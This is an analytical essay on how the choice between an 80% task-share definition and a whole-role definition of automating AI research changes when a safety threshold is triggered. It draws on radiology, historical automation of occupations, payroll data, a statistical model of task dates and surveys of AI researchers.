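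Staff estimates of their own productivity are much higher. In March 2026, 130 of Anthropic's research staff gave a median estimate of a fourfold gain in output with Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought this estimate was somewhat too high. According to The Indian Express, October's twelvefold estimate was double the estimate staff gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

By Amdahl's law, a twelvefold gain means that work that used to take a person 40 hours now takes at most three hours and twenty minutes of their time. This is hard to believe when Claude led only 26% of the company's research work in August. Some staff may have counted work they would never have done without AI, or underestimated how fast they worked before.

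The fourfold figure is easier to reconcile with a company moving about twice as fast. If research staff became four times as productive, and their work had made up two-thirds of the time that progress used to take, the pace would double. Computing, waiting and other people's work would have made up the remaining third. Nobody has published that split for Anthropic, so this is only one way both figures could be right.

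### Why the share and the speed-up come apart

Even if AI does a high share of the tasks, research may speed up only modestly if AI's part isn't much faster after counting the time people spend directing and checking it. If AI took over 82.5% of the invented week but made that part only 1.5 times faster, the whole week's work would go about 1.4 times faster. This model would still meet an 80% task-share definition, unless the company subtracted the time people spent helping it. Anthropic may have been in a similar position in August, when Claude was doing at least large parts of the work in more than 90% of the company's AI research and development. A month later, the company still couldn't find a sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI.

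Automating a smaller share of the job can bring a larger speed-up. Suppose AI does only the researcher's engineering, which takes up 21 of her 40 hours. If AI does it ten times faster, she gets through her work 1.9 times as fast while still making every research decision herself. This AI is far from meeting an 80% task-share definition, and even further from the whole-role definition. METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled while staff used AI mainly as an assistant, which suggests that something similar can happen across a whole company.

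Replacing the researcher completely wouldn't guarantee double the speed of research either. If a lab's projects spent more than half their time waiting for chips, the lab would move less than twice as fast even if a model did everything in her role instantly and without help.

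## Radiology and other jobs that outlived the automation of their core tasks

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans. When AI got good at recognising images in the 2010s, radiology looked like one of the first professional jobs it would take over, because the scans are digital and much of the work is spotting patterns in them. AI can now do parts of that work as well as a specialist, yet American hospitals can't hire enough radiologists. People often cite radiology as evidence against forecasts that AI will soon replace other skilled workers.

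### Geoffrey Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He called it "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He then allowed that it could take until 2026, in a remark that The New Republic quotes but many later accounts omit: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

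Hinton has since revised his forecast. In 2023 he estimated that AI would need another ten to fifteen years to match radiologists. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images (Steve Lohr, *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, 2025). He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most scans together.

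The economist Joshua Gans, who was at the 2016 conference, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton predicted that AI would do the diagnostic task, a question within his expertise. Whether to stop training radiologists also depended on what else they do, what the law allows and how many scans doctors order, so his advice could have been wrong even if his prediction had been right.

The job has grown since then. The number of active radiologists in the United States rose by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist quoted in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Mayo Clinic increased its radiology staff by 55%, to 400 (Radiology Business, *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). In 2025, American diagnostic radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208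 places, 4% more than the year before (Deena Mousa, *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, 2025).

Radiologists' pay also rose. Mousa gives an average income of $520,000 in 2025, over 48% more than in 2015. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a survey that put the 2025 average at $571,000, up 9% in a year. The averages differ, but neither suggests that hospitals need radiologists less. Staff numbers alone could be misleading, because the supply of radiologists is limited and hospitals might have responded to lower demand by employing just as many and paying them less.

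### Why radiologists kept their jobs

Staff radiologists at three hospitals spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, according to a 2012 study cited by Mousa. They spent the rest supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors, teaching, and checking whether a requested scan was the right one. Even if image reading became instant and perfect, these other tasks would take as long as before, so by Amdahl's law such a radiologist could do at most about 1.6 times as much work.

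That study is old and covered only hospital staff. One reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do almost nothing except read scans. If a remote radiologist spends 90% of her time reading, the same calculation gives a tenfold limit. The same tool can therefore affect two people with the same job title very differently.

The tools also cover only part of the reading. Most detect one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them for an ordinary day's work. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but a minority of the scans that American radiologists read. The tools can make mistakes that a person with a little context wouldn't. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

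Accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points when a hospital uses a model trained elsewhere. Hospitals use different equipment and record data differently, and developers often train on undisputed cases that doctors already find easy. Of the models in 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital.

Regulatory and insurance rules also keep doctors involved. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, sets a much higher standard for software that works without a doctor than for software that assists one. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed.

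A few tools have got past these obstacles. IDx-DR checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without a doctor reading them, but its task is very narrow. It may be used only on adults who haven't already been diagnosed with such damage, and it has to reject poor images. Its maker accepts liability if clinics follow the instructions.

Finally, faster reading can lead doctors to order more scans. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans within a year. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. In the United States, the number of scans per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, while visits to doctors didn't rise nearly as much.

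Faster reading probably doesn't explain all of that increase, and demand might have grown strongly without it. An ageing population needs more scans, and emergency doctors order them partly to save time and protect themselves from lawsuits, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026). Radiologists then have to read scans they didn't order.

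Hospitals have had neither a tool that reads everything radiologists read nor permission to use one without a radiologist. Either obstacle would have kept radiologists in work, so their continued employment can't show how much each one mattered.

### When a doctor and a machine work together

Keeping a person involved doesn't guarantee good results. American radiologists began using software to mark suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays) after the FDA approved it in 1998, and by 2010 they used it on about 74% of mammograms. Early trials had been promising, but a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer.

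The software may have made doctors less careful. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, specialists who saw the computer's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without prompts found 68%. The gap was largest for cancers the computer had missed, which suggests that the absence of a prompt reassured doctors.

Newer software can do much better, as a Swedish trial called MASAI showed. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also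 helped the radiologists detect cancers.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the rate of interval cancers as its main outcome. These are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
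|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, at about 82 cases against 93. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41), though some headlines presented it as a proven reduction. The trial aimed to check that AI-supported screening didn't raise the rate by more than 20%, a limit set in advance. The data were consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the AI passed. The increase in the share of cancers caught was statistically significant.

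An earlier analysis of the MASAI trial found that radiologists did 44% less screen reading, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). The AI could not have saved more than half of the readings, however accurate it was, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. To go much beyond 44%, a hospital would have to let the AI clear some scans without a radiologist looking at them, which MASAI didn't test.

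### The argument in New York

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, wants to replace radiologists with AI. He told a panel on 25 March 2026 that "we could replace a great deal" of them "at this moment" if hospitals were ready to take on the regulations. He suggested that AI could read breast scans first and radiologists could check the ones it found abnormal, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*. The head of a smaller Brooklyn hospital agreed and called the idea a "game-changer" for an institution like hers.

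David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital network, said that for women not at high risk, a negative result from his system's AI is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. Breast cancer is rare among screened women, so this figure needs a baseline. The MASAI results imply that roughly 80 in 10,000 women in the AI group had a cancer that was found by screening or diagnosed later. A program that called every mammogram normal would therefore be wrong about 80 times in 10,000. Lubarsky's figure is far lower, though it depends on which women the hospital counted and how long it followed them.

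Radiologists objected. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that readings by AI alone would immediately harm and kill patients. Doctors Council (2026), a union with members in Katz's hospitals, said that AI should strengthen doctors' judgement rather than replace it.

Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, argued that AI wasn't ready and that the savings would be small. Radiology staff account for less than 1% of the health department's $9.2 billion budget, he said in a talk covered in AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. That share could still be tens of millions of dollars a year, and it has no bearing on whether AI can read the scans.

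Rishi Seth raises a different objection in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*. Seth is a radiologist who works for Rad AI, which sells AI tools to radiologists. He argues that without a radiologist, nobody would clearly be responsible for a missed diagnosis, because the hospital, the doctor who ordered the scan and the software company could blame one another. He also thinks AI lacks the judgement to decide what a finding means for a particular patient.

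Most of the people in this argument have something to gain. Katz would save money, radiologists would keep their work, and Seth's employer needs radiologists as customers. They are also arguing about different things. Katz claims AI can do part of the job but the law prevents it. Suhail denies that AI has the ability. Seth's point about responsibility could hold even if Katz were right about AI's ability. These are different kinds of residual task. If the threshold were based on what AI can do, only Suhail's objection and Seth's point about judgement would count against a model.

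A trial could settle part of the dispute. Radiologists would keep reading every mammogram, so no patient would lose the protection of a human reader. Researchers would record which women the AI alone would have cleared, then count the cancers that appeared in that group. Hospitals could run the trial without a change in the law.

### Whether radiology is a special case

*Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, a forum post, argues that the radiologists' experience tells us little about most workers because few jobs are as protected from automation. It cites a random sample of ten AI radiology products, none of which patients could legally use directly. Only one had its own billing code, and hospitals could bill for it only in combination with human work. A competitor who replaced radiologists would therefore face legal barriers, might still have to pay a doctor, and would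 probably get sued when something went wrong.

Ten products is a small sample, but the point about incentives is persuasive. If a hospital gets paid for a doctor's reading even when AI has already done the work, it has little reason to remove the doctor. The post also argues that an offhand remark by a computer scientist was not a serious economic forecast, so its failure shouldn't discredit more careful forecasts.

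Gans draws the opposite conclusion. People have called radiologists the canary in the coal mine, after the birds that miners took underground to detect poisonous gas. He points out that a dead canary might have died of something else, but a live one is good evidence that the air is safe. Radiology was clearly at risk from AI and has done well, so he thinks it should make us more confident that AI won't displace people elsewhere, though he doesn't claim that the signal is perfect.

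His argument works only if radiologists have faced AI that can do their whole job, and mostly they haven't. A hospital with a collection of single-purpose detectors, no permission to use them without a radiologist and no insurance for doing so has not tested this. The case is better evidence about what happens when AI gets very good at one important part of a job. Gans has a good record on that narrower question. Before the recent figures came out, he and his co-authors had listed several tasks that would stay with people, including choosing which images to take and overriding the machine.

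### Weavers, bank tellers and lift operators

Most older jobs also survived a great deal of automation, though they had less legal protection. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), James Bessen looked at what had happened by 2010 to the 271 occupations in the 1950 United States census. Many had disappeared, often because people no longer wanted the service, as with boarding-house keepers. Only one occupation, lift operator, had disappeared largely because of automation.

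Bessen attributes this to the difference between automating most of a job and automating all of it. During the nineteenth century, machines replaced 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, but the number of weaving jobs rose because cloth got cheaper and people bought much more of it. Each yard needed only a fiftieth of the labour, so output had to grow more than fiftyfold for employment to rise. Weaving would easily have met an 80% task-share definition, but mills still needed weavers for the remaining 2%.

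Bank tellers are the most famous example. Cash machines took over much of their work with banknotes, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. From 2000, full-time-equivalent teller jobs grew by about 2% a year. Bessen published this in 2016, but teller employment has since fallen substantially as customers have moved to online and mobile banking and banks have closed branches.

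That decline didn't require a machine that could do everything a teller did. A customer who pays a bill on her phone doesn't need anyone to greet her at a counter or explain a form. The tasks that had kept tellers employed after the cash machine arrived became unnecessary once people stopped visiting the branch. The same thing happened in the earlier example of a lab that stopped holding meetings.

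Even the lift operator's job, the one clear case of a fully automated occupation, didn't vanish in one step. Engineers had an automatic lift by 1900, but Americans took about five decades to get comfortable using one, according to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*. Receptionists and security guards took over some of the operators' other tasks, such as greeting visitors and directing them to the right office (ECN, 2019).

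Bessen's count also understates how hard automation was on many workers, because an occupation can survive with very few people in it. Telephone operators stayed on his list, but the Cato Institute's *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* reports that automatic exchanges nearly eliminated their work, a major source of entry-level jobs, one city at a time. By 1940, callers could dial for themselves at 60% of the exchanges in the AT&T system.

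Work can also move to a better-paid job. Typesetters used to lay out pages from a designer's drawing, and the designer sent back corrections. When desktop publishing software arrived in the 1980s, designers found it easier to lay out the pages themselves. The number of typesetters fell and the number of graphic designers rose. Nobody had built a machine that could do all of a typesetter's work alone, so this may be the closest precedent for a lab where senior researchers direct AI agents instead of junior colleagues.

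### Why one forecast said 47% and another 9%

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They and a group of machine-learning experts judged whether each of 70 occupations could be fully automated with the technology of the time, then used those judgements to estimate the risk for the rest. They judged 37 of the 70 to be automatable, including accountants, bank loan officers and couriers. Three years later, Bessen found that none of the 37 had been completely automated.

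Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, looked at the tasks that individual workers did instead of judging whole occupations. They estimated that 9% of jobs were automatable on average across 21 countries, from 6% in South Korea to 12% in Austria. Occupations that seemed at high risk often included many tasks that were hard to automate, and people with the same job title often did different work.

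Both estimates predate today's AI, so neither is a good forecast now. Most of the difference between them came from the unit of analysis. An expert who thinks of an accountant as someone who adds up figures will call the job automatable, but is less likely to do so after seeing a list of what a particular accountant did last week, including phone calls to clients.

This result shows that a threshold based on a whole job isn't always the stricter one. Frey and Osborne's question about complete automation produced the higher estimate because the experts didn't look closely at the work in each occupation. A company could overestimate a model in the same way if it asks its staff whether the model could replace a junior researcher without having them go through the job's tasks. The whole-role definition is strict only if someone checks the less obvious parts of the role.

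### Young workers since 2022

The best recent evidence on employment comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, employment grew by about 4%.

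Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in the data for July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

The gap came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. It was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. In occupations where they mainly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at replacing knowledge from textbooks than knowledge from experience, which would put recent graduates at a disadvantage.

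They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Some of the differences between exposed and less exposed occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when they account for education. It is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But the gap remains when they exclude technology firms, and it has kept growing long after interest rates peaked, so conditions in the technology industry and interest rates don't fully explain it.

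If AI is partly responsible, the pattern differs from radiology, where hospitals are competing for staff. No licensing rule obliges employers to use young programmers. Employers can also stop hiring juniors before AI can do their whole job, if experienced staff take over the remaining tasks.

A radiologist in training, writing in The New Republic, objected to the idea that AI would take the easy scans and leave doctors the hard ones, because doctors learn to read hard scans by first reading thousands of easy ones.

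### What carries over to AI research

The legal barriers to replacing radiologists mostly don't apply to AI researchers. Nobody needs a licence to run a machine-learning experiment, and no insurer refuses to pay because an AI analysed the results. If an AI company requires human approval for a training run, it can usually change that rule itself. Governments could impose restrictions, but for now an AI company is much freer to replace its researchers than a hospital is to replace its radiologists.

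The technical problems of deploying a model at a new site should also be less severe for an AI company than for a hospital. A hospital typically buys a tool that another organisation trained on scans from elsewhere, and the developer may need new approval to retrain it. An AI company can train and test a model on its own code and start fixing failures the day they appear. Its models are also far less specialised than a detector for lung nodules.

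These differences shorten the delay between AI becoming able to do a task and people relying on it. The delay was about fifty years for lifts, and in radiology it has already lasted years for some kinds of scan. Inside an AI company it could be weeks. The decade that radiologists have had since Hinton's forecast is therefore a poor guide to how long junior AI researchers will keep their jobs.

The difference between the core task and the rest of the job also applies to AI research. Hinton's critics say he knew a lot about computer vision but little about what radiologists do all day. AI developers can't make quite the same mistake about AI research, since it is their own job, but they can still pay too much attention to the part easiest to count, such as code.

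The effect of higher demand on jobs applies only partly to AI research. Researchers will run more experiments as experiments get cheaper, just as doctors ordered more scans when scans got cheaper, and each experiment may need some human attention. But a lab can't increase its experiments fiftyfold, as the mills increased their output of cloth, unless it has the computing power to run them. If chips limit the number of experiments, a lab may use AI to do the same amount of research with fewer people. Higher demand also protects jobs only while some of the work still needs a person. If AI could do the last 2% as well, labs could expand their research by adding computing power, without hiring more researchers.

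AI researchers can over-rely on the machine in almost the same way as radiologists. A researcher reviewing code that an AI reviewer has already approved is in much the same position as a doctor reading a mammogram on which the software flagged nothing. A lab could measure this over-reliance by planting bugs in a few code changes, keeping those changes out of the real codebase, and comparing how many bugs its staff catch with and without seeing the AI's verdict.

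A person can also remain useful after AI does a task better than she does. In Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*, Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz gives the example of an AI that finds 95% of lung nodules when radiologists find 90%. The radiologist will still find some nodules the AI misses. If their errors were unrelated, the two together would miss only one in 200. A hospital would therefore have good reason to keep her, and a lab might keep a junior researcher for the same reason.

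Employment figures therefore can't show whether a model has reached a threshold based on ability. The MASAI trial is a better example because its researchers kept counting missed cancers long after the screening. Researchers testing a model in junior research posts could likewise count the mistakes found over the following six months.

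## How the choice moves the trigger date

Radiologists have kept their jobs for years after AI learned to do part of their work. Whether there is a similar gap in AI research depends on how far apart in time AI learns to do each task in the role. If the role has ten tasks, for example, AI meets an 80% task-share threshold when it can do eight of them. It can't meet the whole-role threshold until it can do all ten, and it may meet it later still if the role includes work that connects the tasks.

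### A worked example with ten tasks

Suppose a role has ten tasks of equal size. Nobody knows when AI will be able to do each one, so we can treat each date as a random draw from the same normal distribution (a bell curve). Its standard deviation is two years, so about two-thirds of dates fall within two years of the average. Suppose also that the dates are independent, so if AI learns to debug early, we still know no more about when it will learn to choose experiments.

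On average, the eighth date then falls 0.66 standard deviations after the mean and the tenth falls 1.54 after it, a gap of 0.88 standard deviations, or about 21 months. A company with an 80% task-share definition would have to add its safeguards almost two years before a company with the whole-role definition, even if they agreed about what AI could do on every task.

| Share of tasks required | Average date with 10 tasks | Average date with 100 tasks |
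|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 months before the mean | About the mean |
| 80% | 16 months after | 20 months after |
| 90% | 24 months after | 30 months after |
| 100% | 37 months after | 60 months after |

With ten tasks, raising the required share from 80% to 90% delays the threshold by about eight months, and requiring all ten delays it by another 13 months. The date when the last task is automated is also harder to predict, because it depends entirely on whichever task turns out to be the hardest. Its standard deviation is about 14 months, compared with ten for the date when the eighth task is automated.

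A longer task list widens the gap between the 80% point and the last date. With 100 tasks, the 80% point is about 0.82 standard deviations after the mean and the last date about 2.5, so the gap nearly doubles to 40 months. The 80% point hardly moves, but the last date moves later because a longer list is more likely to include a task that is exceptionally hard for AI.

Dividing a job into more tasks doesn't make the job harder, though. A finer list delays the whole-role date only if the assessor would otherwise have marked a task as automated too early, for example by counting debugging as automated after seeing AI fix only routine bugs.

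Weighting tasks by hours can shrink or widen the gap between the two dates. In the invented 40-hour week, AI needs to do 32 hours of the work to reach 80%. The six longest tasks would be enough. But writing code takes ten hours, so if AI learned it last, the other nine tasks would total only 30 hours, and AI would meet both definitions on the same day. AI learned to code early, so the first case is much closer to what has happened.

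The bell curve may also date the hardest tasks too early, because it makes very late dates rare. An exponential distribution with the same two-year standard deviation has a longer tail of late dates, which increases the average gap between the eighth and tenth tasks from 21 months to three years.

### When the dates move together

The least realistic assumption in the example is that the dates for the ten tasks are independent. Better models usually improve at many tasks at once, and a shortage of chips would delay progress on all of them. If AI progress as a whole runs a year late, all ten dates are a year late, but the gap between the eighth and the tenth stays the same because it depends only on differences between tasks.

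If every pair of dates has the same correlation, ρ, and each date has a standard deviation of σ, the average gap for ten tasks is:

Gap = 0.88 × σ × √(1 − ρ)

With σ at two years, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the gap from 21 months to 15, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to less than seven. With a correlation of 0.9, a company that updates its assessments twice a year might barely notice the difference between the definitions.

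People who expect AI's weaknesses to all disappear as models get more capable overall are in effect predicting a high correlation, while those who think choosing a research direction needs a different kind of training expect a lower one. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI research, so the 21-month figure illustrates the calculation and isn't a forecast.

### Reading triggers off Anthropic's index

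Anthropic's automation index grades how independently Claude does each piece of the company's research work. It gives real figures for a few hypothetical triggers, none of which Anthropic has adopted as a threshold. Raj reports the August 2026 figures.

| Hypothetical trigger | August 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| AI does at least large parts of 80% of the work (AL3 or above) | More than 90% | Yes |
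| AI leads a quarter of the work (AL4 or above) | 26% | Yes, just |
| AI leads half the work | 26% | No |
| AI leads 80% of the work | 26% | No |
| AI does any measured area fully autonomously (AL5) | None | No |

The company had therefore either crossed the line that month or was well short of it, depending on which row someone had chosen beforehand. The quarter trigger is also very sensitive to the ratings. If all 378 tasks in the index counted equally, an outside evaluator could reverse the result by rating four of them one level lower.

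Claude led less than 1% of the work in February, so the share rose by a little over four percentage points a month. If the index kept rising at that rate, Anthropic would reach the other triggers in February 2027 (Claude leading half the work), September 2027 (80%) and early 2028 (all of it).

But almost any curve can fit two points. Suppose the dates on which Claude takes the lead on each task follow a bell curve, as in the ten-task example, and that it led exactly 1% of the work in February. It would then lead half the work by late October 2026 and 80% by late January 2027, nearly eight months before the straight line reaches 80%. A third curve could flatten out at 40%, if the tasks Claude took over first were the easy ones. The published figures, which cover a six-month rise, fit all three curves equally well.

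### What AI researchers forecast

Surveys of AI researchers show a far larger gap than the ten-task example. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, collected forecasts from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. It asked some of them about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation.

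*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a combined forecast that gave a 50% chance of meeting the first definition by 2047 and the second by 2116, though the two sound almost identical. The dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart, 2027 and 2037.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), both dates moved earlier, the task date to 2042 and the occupation date to 2098.

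| Survey | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The occupation dates have moved around much more than the task dates, so respondents are probably less sure about them. The occupation dates also depend partly on the method. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. Half of the people asked about occupations in 2023 gave probabilities only for the next 50 years, so for them any date after 2073 comes from the curve.

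Curve-fitting can't explain the gap, which is still large in the raw answers. Tom Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data. Among people asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years for all tasks and 70 for all occupations. Among people asked for the probability within 20 years, the median was 30% for all tasks and 2% for all occupations.

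Adamczewski also found that opinion about occupations was split. For 2080 and 2100, many respondents put the chance of full automation near zero and many others put it near certainty, so a date such as 2116 describes few of them. He recommends combining the two questions, which gives a 50% date of 2073. That date may fairly summarize what researchers think about advanced AI in general, but it doesn't help a company writing a threshold, because the company has to choose one definition.

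### The job of AI researcher

Before asking about all occupations, AI Impacts asked about four particular jobs, including AI researcher. According to *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a forum post by a former AI Impacts employee, respondents in 2023 expected AI to automate that job later than any of the 39 individual tasks in the survey, but before every occupation. They expected one of those tasks to take longer than "every task" (2047), so their date for AI researchers must fall between 2047 and 2116, their date for every occupation.

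Respondents to the same survey gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could fine-tune a large language model by itself, a common task for AI researchers. They therefore expected at least 19 years between AI doing that task and AI doing the whole job. Much of that gap is reasonable, since fine-tuning is only a small part of a researcher's work, but it is much longer than the goals of the leading AI companies suggest.

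Between 2016 and 2023, the dates by which AI researchers expected jobs to be automated moved later for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, and earlier only for AI researchers themselves.

### Why similar questions got such different answers

The survey's date for automating every task should never be earlier than its date for automating every job. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, meant "task" to include whole occupations, so machines that can do every task can already do every job. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap between the two dates.

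Careless forecasting could explain some of the 69-year gap. For all tasks, people who gave a probability for a fixed year implied a date about 17 years later than people who named a year for a fixed probability. Both groups were forecasting the same thing, so wording alone can move a forecast by that much. The effect of wording would have to be about four times as large to explain the whole gap.

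The questions also differed in ways that AI Impacts hadn't meant to test. AI Impacts told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the task question. But few respondents would have expected a war or disaster to delay automation by 69 years, and according to the forum post, most people probably didn't read the wording that closely. Some respondents may also have forecast when employers would actually replace people, although AI Impacts told them to consider only what was feasible.

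Another possibility is that people pictured mental work when they read "tasks" and included physical work when they read "occupations". That can't be the whole explanation, because AI research involves very little physical work and respondents still expected it to be automated later than installing the electrical wiring in a house, one of the 39 tasks.

The forum post favours the explanation that fits best, which is that people imagine a task as narrow and well specified. A job also includes vague responsibilities that nobody would write down as a task. The examples probably strengthened this impression, since people in the task group had often just made forecasts about things like folding laundry, whereas the occupation group had been thinking about surgeons. If this is right, the respondents were making the same distinction as the task-share and whole-role definitions, even though the survey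 wasn't meant to draw one.

AI Impacts could use data it already has to test whether the example tasks shaped what people thought a task was. Each person saw only a few of the 39 tasks, chosen at random. If those who saw easy ones gave earlier dates for "every task", that would show the examples had an effect. Asking the same people both questions would be better still, because anyone who gave dates 70 years apart could explain why.

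I would not take the 56 or 69 years literally for a threshold about AI researchers, because "all occupations" includes jobs far less suited to automation than AI research, and the last job to be automated sets the date. But respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, so the difference in their answers must come from the questions rather than the people. This is unusually clean evidence that "every task" and "the whole job" mean different things even to experts.

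### Current forecasts and how strict they are

More recent forecasts show the same pattern, though less cleanly, because both the definitions and the forecasters differ.

| Forecast | What AI must be able to do | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff survey | At least 80% of the respondent's current work | Anthropic staff | More than half expect it by 2030 |
| Cybernews survey | A wide range of intellectual tasks, as well as a well-trained person | 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | 66% say it exists or will within five years |
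| Forecasting Research Institute | Beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Expert panel, April and May 2026 | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, December 2024 | 50% chance by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, December 2024 | 50% chance by 2098 |

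The first row comes from *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) and uses almost exactly an 80% task-share definition. It also fixes the list of tasks by asking about people's current work. But Sacher and colleagues asked American workers the same question, and only 5% expected AI to do that much of their work by 2030. Both groups were given the same definition, so the choice of forecaster can matter as much as the choice of definition. Anthropic's staff know more about the newest models, but many also do work that is unusually easy for AI.

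In the same survey, 39% of American adults expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Many people evidently find it easier to imagine AI making such a discovery than doing most of an ordinary job.

The Cybernews figures come from Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample is small, and volunteers in an online survey may not be typical of AI researchers. The definition is also much looser than the one in the third row, since AI could do "a wide range" of tasks and still be unable to do others.

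That third row, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, is the closest of these to a whole-role definition for office work. The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, which implies only about a 40% chance by 2050, so the overall median date is later. The institute's superforecasters, who have strong records of accurate prediction, gave a median of 2047.

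The dates in the table don't depend only on how strict each definition is. AI Impacts' task definition includes physical work and should be harder to meet than the Forecasting Research Institute's, yet the AI Impacts date is eight years earlier. The AI Impacts answers are also from 2024, before much of the recent progress, and Portfolio notes that the survey probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies. A company could claim that its threshold was either four or seventy years away, depending on which of these forecasts it chose to quote.

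### The delay before anyone notices

The trigger date is the day someone judges that AI has met the threshold, which can be well after AI became able to meet it. Even a regular measurement takes time to reach the public. For example, Anthropic's index figure for August came out on 17 September.

Tests can also become too short to measure a model's abilities when the result matters most. Anthropic reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. In November 2026, at least seven months after Anthropic had the model, METR published results from a set with much longer tasks. If a threshold had required a week of independent work, the old tests couldn't have shown whether the model met it.

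The delay in confirming that AI has reached the threshold is likely to be longer under the whole-role definition. The last tasks AI learns will often be those with slow feedback, such as choosing a research direction, and slow feedback also makes it harder to confirm quickly that AI has learned them. Suppose a company updates a task index every three months and needs another month to publish it. On average, it would report that AI had crossed 80% about two and a half months after it happened. To confirm the whole role, the company might place the model in junior posts for three months and then count the mistakes that come to light over the next six. Even if the trial began the day the model became able to do the job, the result would come nine months later. The 21-month gap in the ten-task example would grow to about 27.5 months.

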